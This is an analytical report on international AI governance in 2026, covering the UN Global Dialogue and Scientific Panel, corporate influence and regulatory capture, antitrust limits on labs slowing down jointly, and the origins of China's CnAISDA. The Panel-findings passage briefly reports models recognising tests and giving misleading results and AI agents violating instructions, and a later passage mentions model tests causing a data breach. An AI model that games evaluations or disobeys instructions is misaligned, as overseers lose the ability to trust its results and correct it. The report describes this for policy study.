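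The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, Newsday (2026) reported. The other 72 member states did not vote, so even in a forum open to every country, not all of them take part.

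### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 companies, charities, universities and other organisations. Thirty of the 193 UN members sent no delegation.

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by warning against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future. According to Tanner and colleagues, he proposed a pledge on child safety, asked for guaranteed access for developing countries and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the resolution had excluded from the Dialogue's remit. The European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

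In the safety session on the second day, Costa Rica's representative said the world had enough principles and needed "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She proposed "minimal viable interoperability", which would let countries keep different laws but make their safety evidence comparable. Before the 2027 Dialogue, governments would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Later they might accept each other's audits, so a poorer country would not have to repeat a test that another country had already done well.

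Two speakers at the same session had tried something like this. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said his team had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework for AI developers with the framework of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and found some gaps but many more similarities. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys was less encouraging. His company had tried to use AI to match requirements across rulebooks and found that the same word could involve different work. In one international standard, he said, "transparency" means that a developer can explain what a model does, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Both accounts can be right, since frameworks with the same aims may require engineers to do different things. A universal forum could usefully work through such differences, but it would have very little time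 to do so in two days a year.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence". As the UN Innovation Network gives them, they are:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
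- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on this together.

### Capacity-building or safety

Before the meeting, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society. It received more than 1,500 written submissions, and the groups disagreed about what mattered most. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU, and most of the others put safety first. Transparency, human oversight, and the social, economic and cultural effects of AI also ranked high. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

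The difference may be smaller than it sounds. The questionnaire, which OECD (2026) reproduced along with the answers, asked each respondent to choose up to four themes for urgent action, so the ranking probably reflects how often each group chose a theme. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. Respondents also volunteered, so they are not a representative sample of any group.

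The other groups also wanted different things, and two organisations that both chose "safety" could mean very different things by it. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". GSA (2026), in a submission published by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, wanted governments to agree on red lines and work out how to suspend systems that pose unacceptable risks. PNAI (2026), a policy network of the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum, wanted developing countries to help make decisions and to get the money to carry them out.

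The split still matters because governments, unlike the other groups, negotiate UN texts. If most of them want computing power and training first, a proposal that offers only restrictions is unlikely to win their support. China's WAICO appeals to the same governments by offering training and imposing few obligations.

Much of what these governments want would also make AI safer. A duty to report AI accidents achieves little in a country where nobody can receive or investigate the reports. The Panel suggests that creating national and regional AI safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators may help build capacity. Spending on such institutes would serve both priorities.

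Open-weight models are a harder case. A country that runs one on its own computers can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company or government can switch it off. But users can also remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Scientists might propose a norm that developers not release the weights of models above a certain level of capability. This would give everyone some protection from cyberattacks, but it would be hardest on countries that cannot afford to train their own model and do not trust a foreign supplier. Their governments could reasonably refuse unless they were offered something in exchange, such as guaranteed access to a hosted model.

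A climate principle might supply the terms of such a deal. In its submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, asks governments to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities". In climate agreements, this means that every country must act, but those that did more to cause the problem and can better afford to fix it must do more. For AI, the countries that host large developers might accept strict duties and pay for testing elsewhere. The principle would need limits, because a single country with an exemption to distribute a dangerous model could undo everyone else's restraint, whereas a poor country's extra carbon emissions add only a little to the global total. Giving poorer countries money and more time is safer than exempting them.

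### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was meant to give all these governments the same evidence. More than 2,600 people applied. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the applications, Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. The members come from 37 countries. Eight members are from Africa, and the United States and China have two each. Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

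The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its main findings include the following:

- AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.
- Companies largely design the tests of their own systems. Some models can recognise a test and give misleading results.
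- Nobody has a reliable method of keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and there is growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions.
- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.
- By a UN trade body's count, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.
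- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to codes of ethics, but they rarely measure whether they work in practice.

Together these findings leave governments with what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They may choose the wrong rules if they act now, but better evidence may come too late if they wait for it. The Panel could not say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, or how much it increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

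At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The United States had restored access to Fable 5 the night before. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Ressa said the report's restraint made it usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

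That restraint makes the report easier for rival governments to accept but also easier to ignore, because they can welcome the findings and do nothing. The need for agreement among 40 people has a similar effect. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so a danger left out of the report is not necessarily minor.

The Panel has not avoided recommendations entirely. In a passage on governance, its members call structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describe a UN platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. The wording is cautious, but the United States objects to the UN having that role, so an American official who wanted to reject the whole report could cite this passage.

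### Doubts about the Panel's independence

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, think the Panel has yet to show that it is independent of companies or states. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But its report gives no amounts or conditions for the donations and includes no declarations of members' interests. The researchers stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

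They also complain that the report presents a broad consensus without showing where members disagreed, although documenting disagreement is part of the Panel's job. They say it criticises companies for testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from companies and people close to them. It also gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. That emphasis, they add, matches the interests of some prominent members, and the report does not explain how the Panel chose it.

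The researchers want the Panel to:

1. publish its method for weighing evidence and settling disagreements
2. publish records of its deliberations
3. set out competing views where members do not agree

They also want all interests and donations disclosed and a standing committee to manage conflicts of interest. They ask governments to pool their funding and to separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which is part of a UN office that has its own policy aims.

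The Panel's report addresses some of these points. The Panel's members had "full discretion" over the content, so governments did not approve it line by line as they do the UN climate panel's summaries. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who helped draft the report work for the United Nations University but answer to the Panel on substance.

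These safeguards protect better against pressure from states than against the influence of money. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest at nomination and throughout their terms, but it does not provide for public access to the disclosures. It does call for voluntary contributions to be made public, which supports the request for amounts. Publishing the disclosures and the amounts would take the Panel little effort. Britain had asked it in February to agree on and publish its working procedures, so the request does not come only from critics. One of the Swedish researchers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and she moderated a discussion at the Dialogue.

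Speed is another problem for the AI panel. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, which gives outsiders time to review the drafts. The AI panel must report every year, and Ressa said it wrote its first report in about a month and a half. A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, but a faster one leaves more errors for others to find. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the panel redundant because UNESCO and ITU already cover the subject, but neither agency has a standing mandate to assess the science of AI every year.

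### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers, meaning countries that lack the leading developers but have money, customers or useful industries, might get further by acting as a group, without waiting for all 193 UN members to agree. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, made this case at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she argued that such countries could shape AI safety through pooled resources, market influence and new kinds of regulation.

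Public procurement shows how the market part could work. Suppose ten health ministries each want an AI assistant for nurses. A ministry buying alone is a small customer and has to take the standard product. If all ten issue one tender that requires tests in their own languages and prompt reports of serious errors, a developer can meet those terms once and win ten contracts. Offering the same terms to everyone may then be cheaper for the developer. The ministries can enforce the terms through the contract, without a treaty.

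Pooling resources could help countries that cannot afford to test or build models alone. The Panel thinks developing AI now takes so much data, money, energy and computing power that coalitions may have to combine theirs. It mentions a Global Fund on AI, proposed by Guterres, as a possible source of finance. Southeast Asian countries have started with safety, creating an ASEAN AI Safety Network in 2025 under Malaysia's lead. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi event that standards have no impact without an agency to enforce them.

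Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that a small state cannot dictate rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but it can turn science into good policy and test whether the policy works. She compared this with aviation, where regulators do long research and simulation before deciding how far apart aircraft must be on a runway.

Some middle powers have more leverage than that. The Dutch company ASML supplies at least 80 per cent of the world market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. But if the Dutch government used this position to demand safer AI, it would risk losing exports and starting a dispute with the US government.

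Coalitions are also easy to split. A developer could offer one of the ten health ministries a discount to buy alone, which would leave the other nine with less bargaining power. A group of middle powers also would not necessarily speak for the poorest countries, which have small markets and little to pool. If it left them out, it would be another group making rules for countries outside it.

### Slow, abstract and weak on safety

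Critics of universal forums have good evidence that these forums stay abstract. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue aim for a roadmap to take governments "from fragmentation to execution". But the four areas of convergence from Geneva contain no deadlines and assign no tasks. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts found the talks high-level and the way forward unclear. Participants in Geneva also called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua.

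The worry that universal forums weaken the focus on safety also has some support. Most groups outside government had put safety first, yet none of the four areas mentions testing frontier models or losing control of them. A forum that needs broad agreement will tend to settle on goals that almost nobody opposes, such as protecting children or building skills. Excluding military AI removes another set of dangers from the agenda.

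Experts in the same discussion, however, credited the Panel's report with taking the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it focuses too much on catastrophic risk. The UN process has therefore brought severe risks to the attention of every government, including many that had never been part of such a discussion. Those governments have not yet agreed on what to do about the risks.

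Smaller forums are not always more decisive. The G7 has only seven member countries and its own Hiroshima process for AI developers. It updated the process's reporting framework in May 2026, but when its leaders met in France the next month, their texts did not mention the process. Slowness is a fair criticism of the Dialogue, but a smaller group can still move first and bring a tested rule to the UN later.

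The Dialogue may have only one more session in which to improve. The resolution calls it annual but schedules only two sessions, the second in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that session must also hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments would have to agree to these, unlike the Geneva summary, so they will be a better test of whether countries that put capacity-building first will accept anything specific on safety.

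The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The same review covers the Panel's terms of reference, but its members have been appointed until February 2029. If governments let the Dialogue lapse and keep the Panel, its scientists will still have to produce a report for them every year but will no longer have the meeting where they are supposed to present it.

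## The view that companies must take part, and the objection that they write their own rules

A handful of companies will have to carry out whatever governments agree about frontier AI, inside or outside the UN. Supporters of company participation argue that an agreement made without those companies would probably contain the wrong requirements. Critics answer that companies invited to advise on rules will end up with the rules they want.

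### Why governments need the companies

A developer knows how its model behaved in testing long before anyone else does. In the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants complained that they could see little of how frontier laboratories manage risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. One participant found this more alarming because tests of unreleased OpenAI models had recently led to a breach of internal data at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Officials drafting a rule that requires companies to report such incidents would want to ask OpenAI's engineers how and how quickly they noticed this one.

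Companies also control access to unreleased models. A government that wants to test one needs the developer's cooperation unless a law compels access, and the American arrangements for early access are voluntary. Engineers then have to put any agreed rule into practice. Before diplomats sign an agreement, engineers could warn them that a proposed test takes six weeks, or that models have learned to recognise it.

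Even researchers who worry about corporate influence accept much of the case for including companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise.

### Lunch with the G7

Companies have taken part most prominently so far at the G7 summit in Évian, France, where the leaders held a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives on the last day, 17 June 2026. It was the first G7 summit that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all attended. Behram (2026), in *The Company They Keep*, observes that the G7 had until recently treated such executives as people to be regulated.

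The hosts kept the press out, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports the main remarks. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told the leaders. He asked for an international forum to set standards for testing and assess risks impartially, while Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Amodei also proposed excluding China from a trade in chips and critical components, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. He and Hassabis called for American leadership five days after a US order forced Anthropic to shut down its two best models.

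The companies would benefit from one set of rules in many countries. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, thinks this was their main purpose. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he interprets Amodei's plea to "resist the temptation to splinter" as a request for uniform regulation. Axios understood the same words as a call for democracies to stand together against authoritarian states, which would also suit Anthropic.

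The governments wanted reliable access to the models. Altman met many of the leaders separately, and they told him repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said on his way to the summit that the Anthropic shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). But at the lunch he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. France had also invited smaller developers, and some of them came to find customers. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere was looking for partnerships that would let countries own their models, data and computing power.

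The lunch produced no binding commitments, but the G7 leaders did agree at Évian on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). This is close to what Altman requested. However, officials normally settle most of a summit's text before the leaders arrive, so a lunch on the final day probably came too late to shape it. If companies influenced the wording, they more likely did so in earlier talks with officials.

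### Seats at the UN, in Shanghai and at academic conferences

A new body linked to the UN gives executives a more lasting place. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with 44 members. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. The other members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Not all the companies develop AI. *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*, published by Compare the Cloud, lists the chief executives of FedEx and Vodafone among the founders.

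At their first meeting, on 8 July, the commissioners made it a priority to help people who are still offline. Including companies makes sense for that purpose because a minister from Togo or Namibia can talk directly to the people who decide where to build data centres. The companies, in turn, meet possible customers in a setting that carries the UN's prestige.

According to ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, the members will also consider how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Huang and Jassy's presence is more awkward here, because they run two of the companies that benefit most from that concentration. They understand it better than almost anyone, but they also have more to lose from a recommendation to reduce it. ITU staff, who serve as the commission's secretariat, could ask independent researchers for evidence on its effects.

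At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, companies appear mostly as exhibitors and speakers. Officials announced more than 300 product launches and over 140 forums for the July 2026 conference, which the Shanghai government organised with five national ministries and agencies. China's planning agency used the event to publish a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries. Developers find buyers at the conference, and the government can show working products to foreign ministers alongside its proposals for global governance.

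Companies send policy staff and researchers to academic meetings too, as SenseTime and Alibaba did in Hong Kong. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) note in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that large technology companies are also major sponsors of three leading conferences on the social effects of computing. One of the three accepted this paper, so sponsorship does not keep all criticism off the programme. The researchers worry that sponsorship improves a company's image and helps the company identify academics who might be useful.

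### American and Chinese companies and their governments

American executives sometimes contradict their government in public. In June Amodei wrote that President Trump's new order on frontier AI should have gone further. In September Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". But the US government buys AI and controls its export, so executives have good reason to be tactful. Altman assured the leaders at Évian that American law would govern OpenAI, and Amodei's proposal to keep China out of the chip trade suited the US government.

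No Chinese company was on the guest list at Évian. Chinese companies do speak in Shanghai, but their government runs that event, which makes it harder to tell whether speakers are giving their own views. Still, participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise observed that Chinese officials mostly talk about spreading AI through the economy and helping other countries use it, whereas Chinese companies talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence much as American companies do.

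This suggests that a company's speaker can have different ambitions from the state's. The speaker can probably also support ideas that the government has not adopted. For example, senior figures from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed the IDAIS call for red lines and international audits in 2024. But the Chinese government had already called for human control of AI, so the signatories were not opposing an official policy.

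Open opposition is riskier. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulation at a forum in Shanghai. Less than two weeks later, the Chinese authorities halted the record share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Regulators had other reasons to worry about Ant, whose lending had grown quickly, but few executives would want to risk the same outcome. A future dispute over open models could show how much freedom companies have. If Beijing stops foreigners from downloading Chinese models, public criticism of the decision by an Alibaba speaker at an international forum would be good evidence of independence. Silence would be harder to interpret, because the company might agree with the decision.

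### Regulatory capture

Letting companies shape their own rules risks what social scientists call regulatory capture. In the economist George Stigler's classic account of 1971, established companies welcome strict rules that keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest because an industry influenced the people who made it. Under this definition, weak rules can be a sign of capture as much as strict ones. The definition excludes bad laws that companies did not influence and good laws that they lobbied for.

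*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect the problem in AI. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the people they regulate. Officials who recognise this look for experts, many of whom work for the companies.

To find out how companies exert influence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States. The table lists the channels the interviewees mentioned most often.

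| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, for example by hosting workshops on which harms matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and invite officials to dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicise only favourable ones |
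| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the news coverage that officials and voters see |

International forums offer several of these channels at once. An executive who sits beside a president gains status and can suggest which problems deserve attention.

Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, and only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. The interviewers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the industry's own account is missing. Most of the experts still did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Lobbying has grown since then. *Generative Influence*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked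 on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as private meetings and hiring former officials, and two members of the team labelled each of 100 articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' existing collection. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The average rose from about two per Reuters article around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit.

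These numbers are weak evidence of how often companies get their way, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs. The list of mechanisms includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be serious but doesn't show that a company influenced a regulator. The labels also depended heavily on judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers agreed completely on only 21 articles and had no label in common on 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 per cent of the Reuters stories.

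*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found less cause for alarm in a more formal channel, the comments that people and organisations send to US agencies about AI policy. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. Businesses offered less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, business comments should have contained the most evidence. But anyone can submit or read these comments, and a company has less need to cite sources in them when its chief executive can speak to a president in private.

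The clearest case of companies' promises reaching an international text is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 issued in 2023. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden White House, as saying that the code was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments that leading companies had made to that White House. This influence was not necessarily capture, because White House officials had helped to shape the commitments, and the public benefits if developers test their models for biological threats, as the code recommends.

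France's reversal on the EU's AI Act looks more like capture. French officials had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. In the meantime, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had co-founded the AI company Mistral and warned that the act "could kill Mistral". However, President Macron had supported French start-ups since 2017, so he may have needed little persuading.

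### What the companies reply

Companies can point out that some of them are asking for stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes political institutions as slow compared with AI, which in four years has gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous models and to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company that only wanted to be left alone would be unlikely to ask for a regulator that could stop its products.

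Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In August the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Amodei responded with a long public defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Baker's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

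The interviews by Wei and colleagues contain better arguments on both sides. An economist at a think tank doubted that regulation could do much to keep out newcomers when training a model already costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks for a law requiring what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. One test of a proposed rule is therefore how much the company proposing it would have to change. Compulsory tests might cost Anthropic little if it already runs them, but a regulator with the power to block a release could cost it a great deal.

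Wheeler would accept the standards body that executives proposed at Évian, with two changes. Governments and civil society would help write the standards, and companies would have to follow them. His model is the task force against money laundering that the G7 set up in 1989, because countries that ignore its standards risk being put on a financial blacklist. He would also have the standards cover how AI companies treat smaller businesses that depend on their models and computing power. The executives might find this less attractive than common technical tests.

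### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, limits what rival companies can agree on, even for the sake of safety. Suppose two laboratories share a method for detecting that a model is helping someone to make a pathogen. Their customers get safer products and lose nothing. But if they agree that neither will release its next model before March, customers have to wait for a better product, and a court might find the agreement illegal even if the laboratories meant well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

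AI companies faced this problem in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development and improving safety. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

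The subscribers object to a private agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They will have to prove that such an agreement existed. American courts do not infer a conspiracy just because rivals act alike, and executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This pressure gives the companies a motive to agree, since any company that slowed alone could lose customers. But the employees were asking the government to support a global effort, which weakens the claim that they were planning a private deal.

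Amodei had foreseen this difficulty, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because companies could use it to collude.

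A waiver from the administration might not be enough, because customers can bring antitrust cases themselves. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop a lawsuit like this one. Protection from customers' lawsuits would generally require a statute.

Forum organisers can still invite rival companies to compare safety tests or describe accidents at fairly low legal risk, as long as the discussion avoids prices and release dates. Companies that want a joint slowdown would be safer asking governments to order it, although critics would then ask whether the companies had drafted the order themselves.

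## Do ideas from expert meetings reach governments?

Scientists and executives can ask governments to test models or slow AI down, but their requests have no effect unless they reach someone with the power to act on them. The founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, is a well-documented case in which international contacts between experts may have influenced a government. The official channel between the United States and China matters more, but much less is known about how its agreements came about. The evidence of expert influence is also stronger for CnAISDA on all four marks: timing, wording, a named intermediary and the lack of a simpler explanation.

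### How China got its counterpart to the safety institutes

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, traced the founding of CnAISDA through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Their account begins in the late 2010s, when a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. This worry first appeared clearly in policy in 2021, when China's science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan chaired the advisory body behind the norms.

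The Chinese government already held that people must stay in control of AI two years before the first IDAIS meeting and the Bletchley summit, so it could not have got the idea from either. But the binding rules it issued between 2021 and 2023, which covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, were mainly about content that the Communist Party did not want people to see.

In 2023 Chinese experts began to sign international warnings about AI. In May several signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first IDAIS statement followed in October. In November China attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think those announcements gave leading Chinese experts the idea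 of setting up a Chinese counterpart.

For months there was no sign that the government would agree. In June 2024 the subject came up on a panel of Chinese and Western experts at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist in the United States who campaigns on AI risk, led several Chinese panellists to respond warmly to the idea of a Chinese institute. The same month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

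In July the Communist Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting of the leadership to set economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for safety also means security, and the decision did not specify which risks the system should cover. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A provincial official went further in the *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier safety technology". Anyone who wanted an institute could now argue that it served a party goal, although the party had not promised one.

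Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official announcement came only in February 2025, when Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the other institutes at a side event of the Paris summit. By then ten jurisdictions had launched such an institute.

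### The people who carried the idea

CnAISDA passes the carrier test more easily than most claims of influence. Singer and colleagues name four people who helped to build it, and all of them had contacts both abroad and in Beijing:

- Andrew Yao co-founded IDAIS. He is the only winner in China of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and President Xi has sent him a public letter of praise.
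- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and had signed two IDAIS statements.
- Fu Ying leads the Tsinghua centre that holds the dialogue with Brookings.
- Zeng Yi sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and signed the statement on extinction. He also belongs to a national committee that helps shape China's AI policy.

It is less clear who in government they took the idea to. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry gave it. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. They also do not describe a meeting at which one of the four persuaded an official. Their evidence shows that people with access to government wanted an institute. This is considerably stronger evidence than a statement that participants briefed officials, but it does not document the decision.

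The wording of CnAISDA's launch document also suggests that international contacts influenced it. It calls on scientists and governments to agree on "risks and red lines" and to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". IDAIS had proposed its red lines in Beijing the year before. Human extinction was a prominent concern in the international statements that Chinese experts signed, whereas China's own AI rules had mostly dealt with content. Other parts of the document come from Chinese diplomacy, such as the central role it gives the United Nations and the stock phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits".

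Ideas seem to have moved in both directions. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, IDAIS used almost the same phrase in the title of its Venice statement. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu challenged her foreign colleague Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open-source models. She argued that these models may be easier to misuse but that their openness helps people find faults.

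The timing is consistent with international influence, but the idea of a national safety institute came from governments rather than an expert meeting. The British and American governments announced their institutes at a government summit seven months before the panel in Beijing discussed the idea. Chinese experts took it up after governments had made it respectable, and adapted it to their own political system.

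Singer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for Beijing's support, which they think came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. As other countries founded institutes, China risked having no obvious body to send to their meetings. Beijing might well have created a counterpart for that reason even if no scientist had raised the risk of extinction.

That explanation accounts better for why CnAISDA exists than for why it emphasizes catastrophic risk. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. China also wanted to take part in international discussions, and it could have done so with an equally mild document. The emphasis on catastrophic risk more likely came from the experts, who had been signing statements about it for nearly two years.

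### What CnAISDA has and has not changed

The experts got a new organisation, CnAISDA, but no new duty for Chinese developers. As of June 2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and it did not test models itself. It seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website appeared to exist only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

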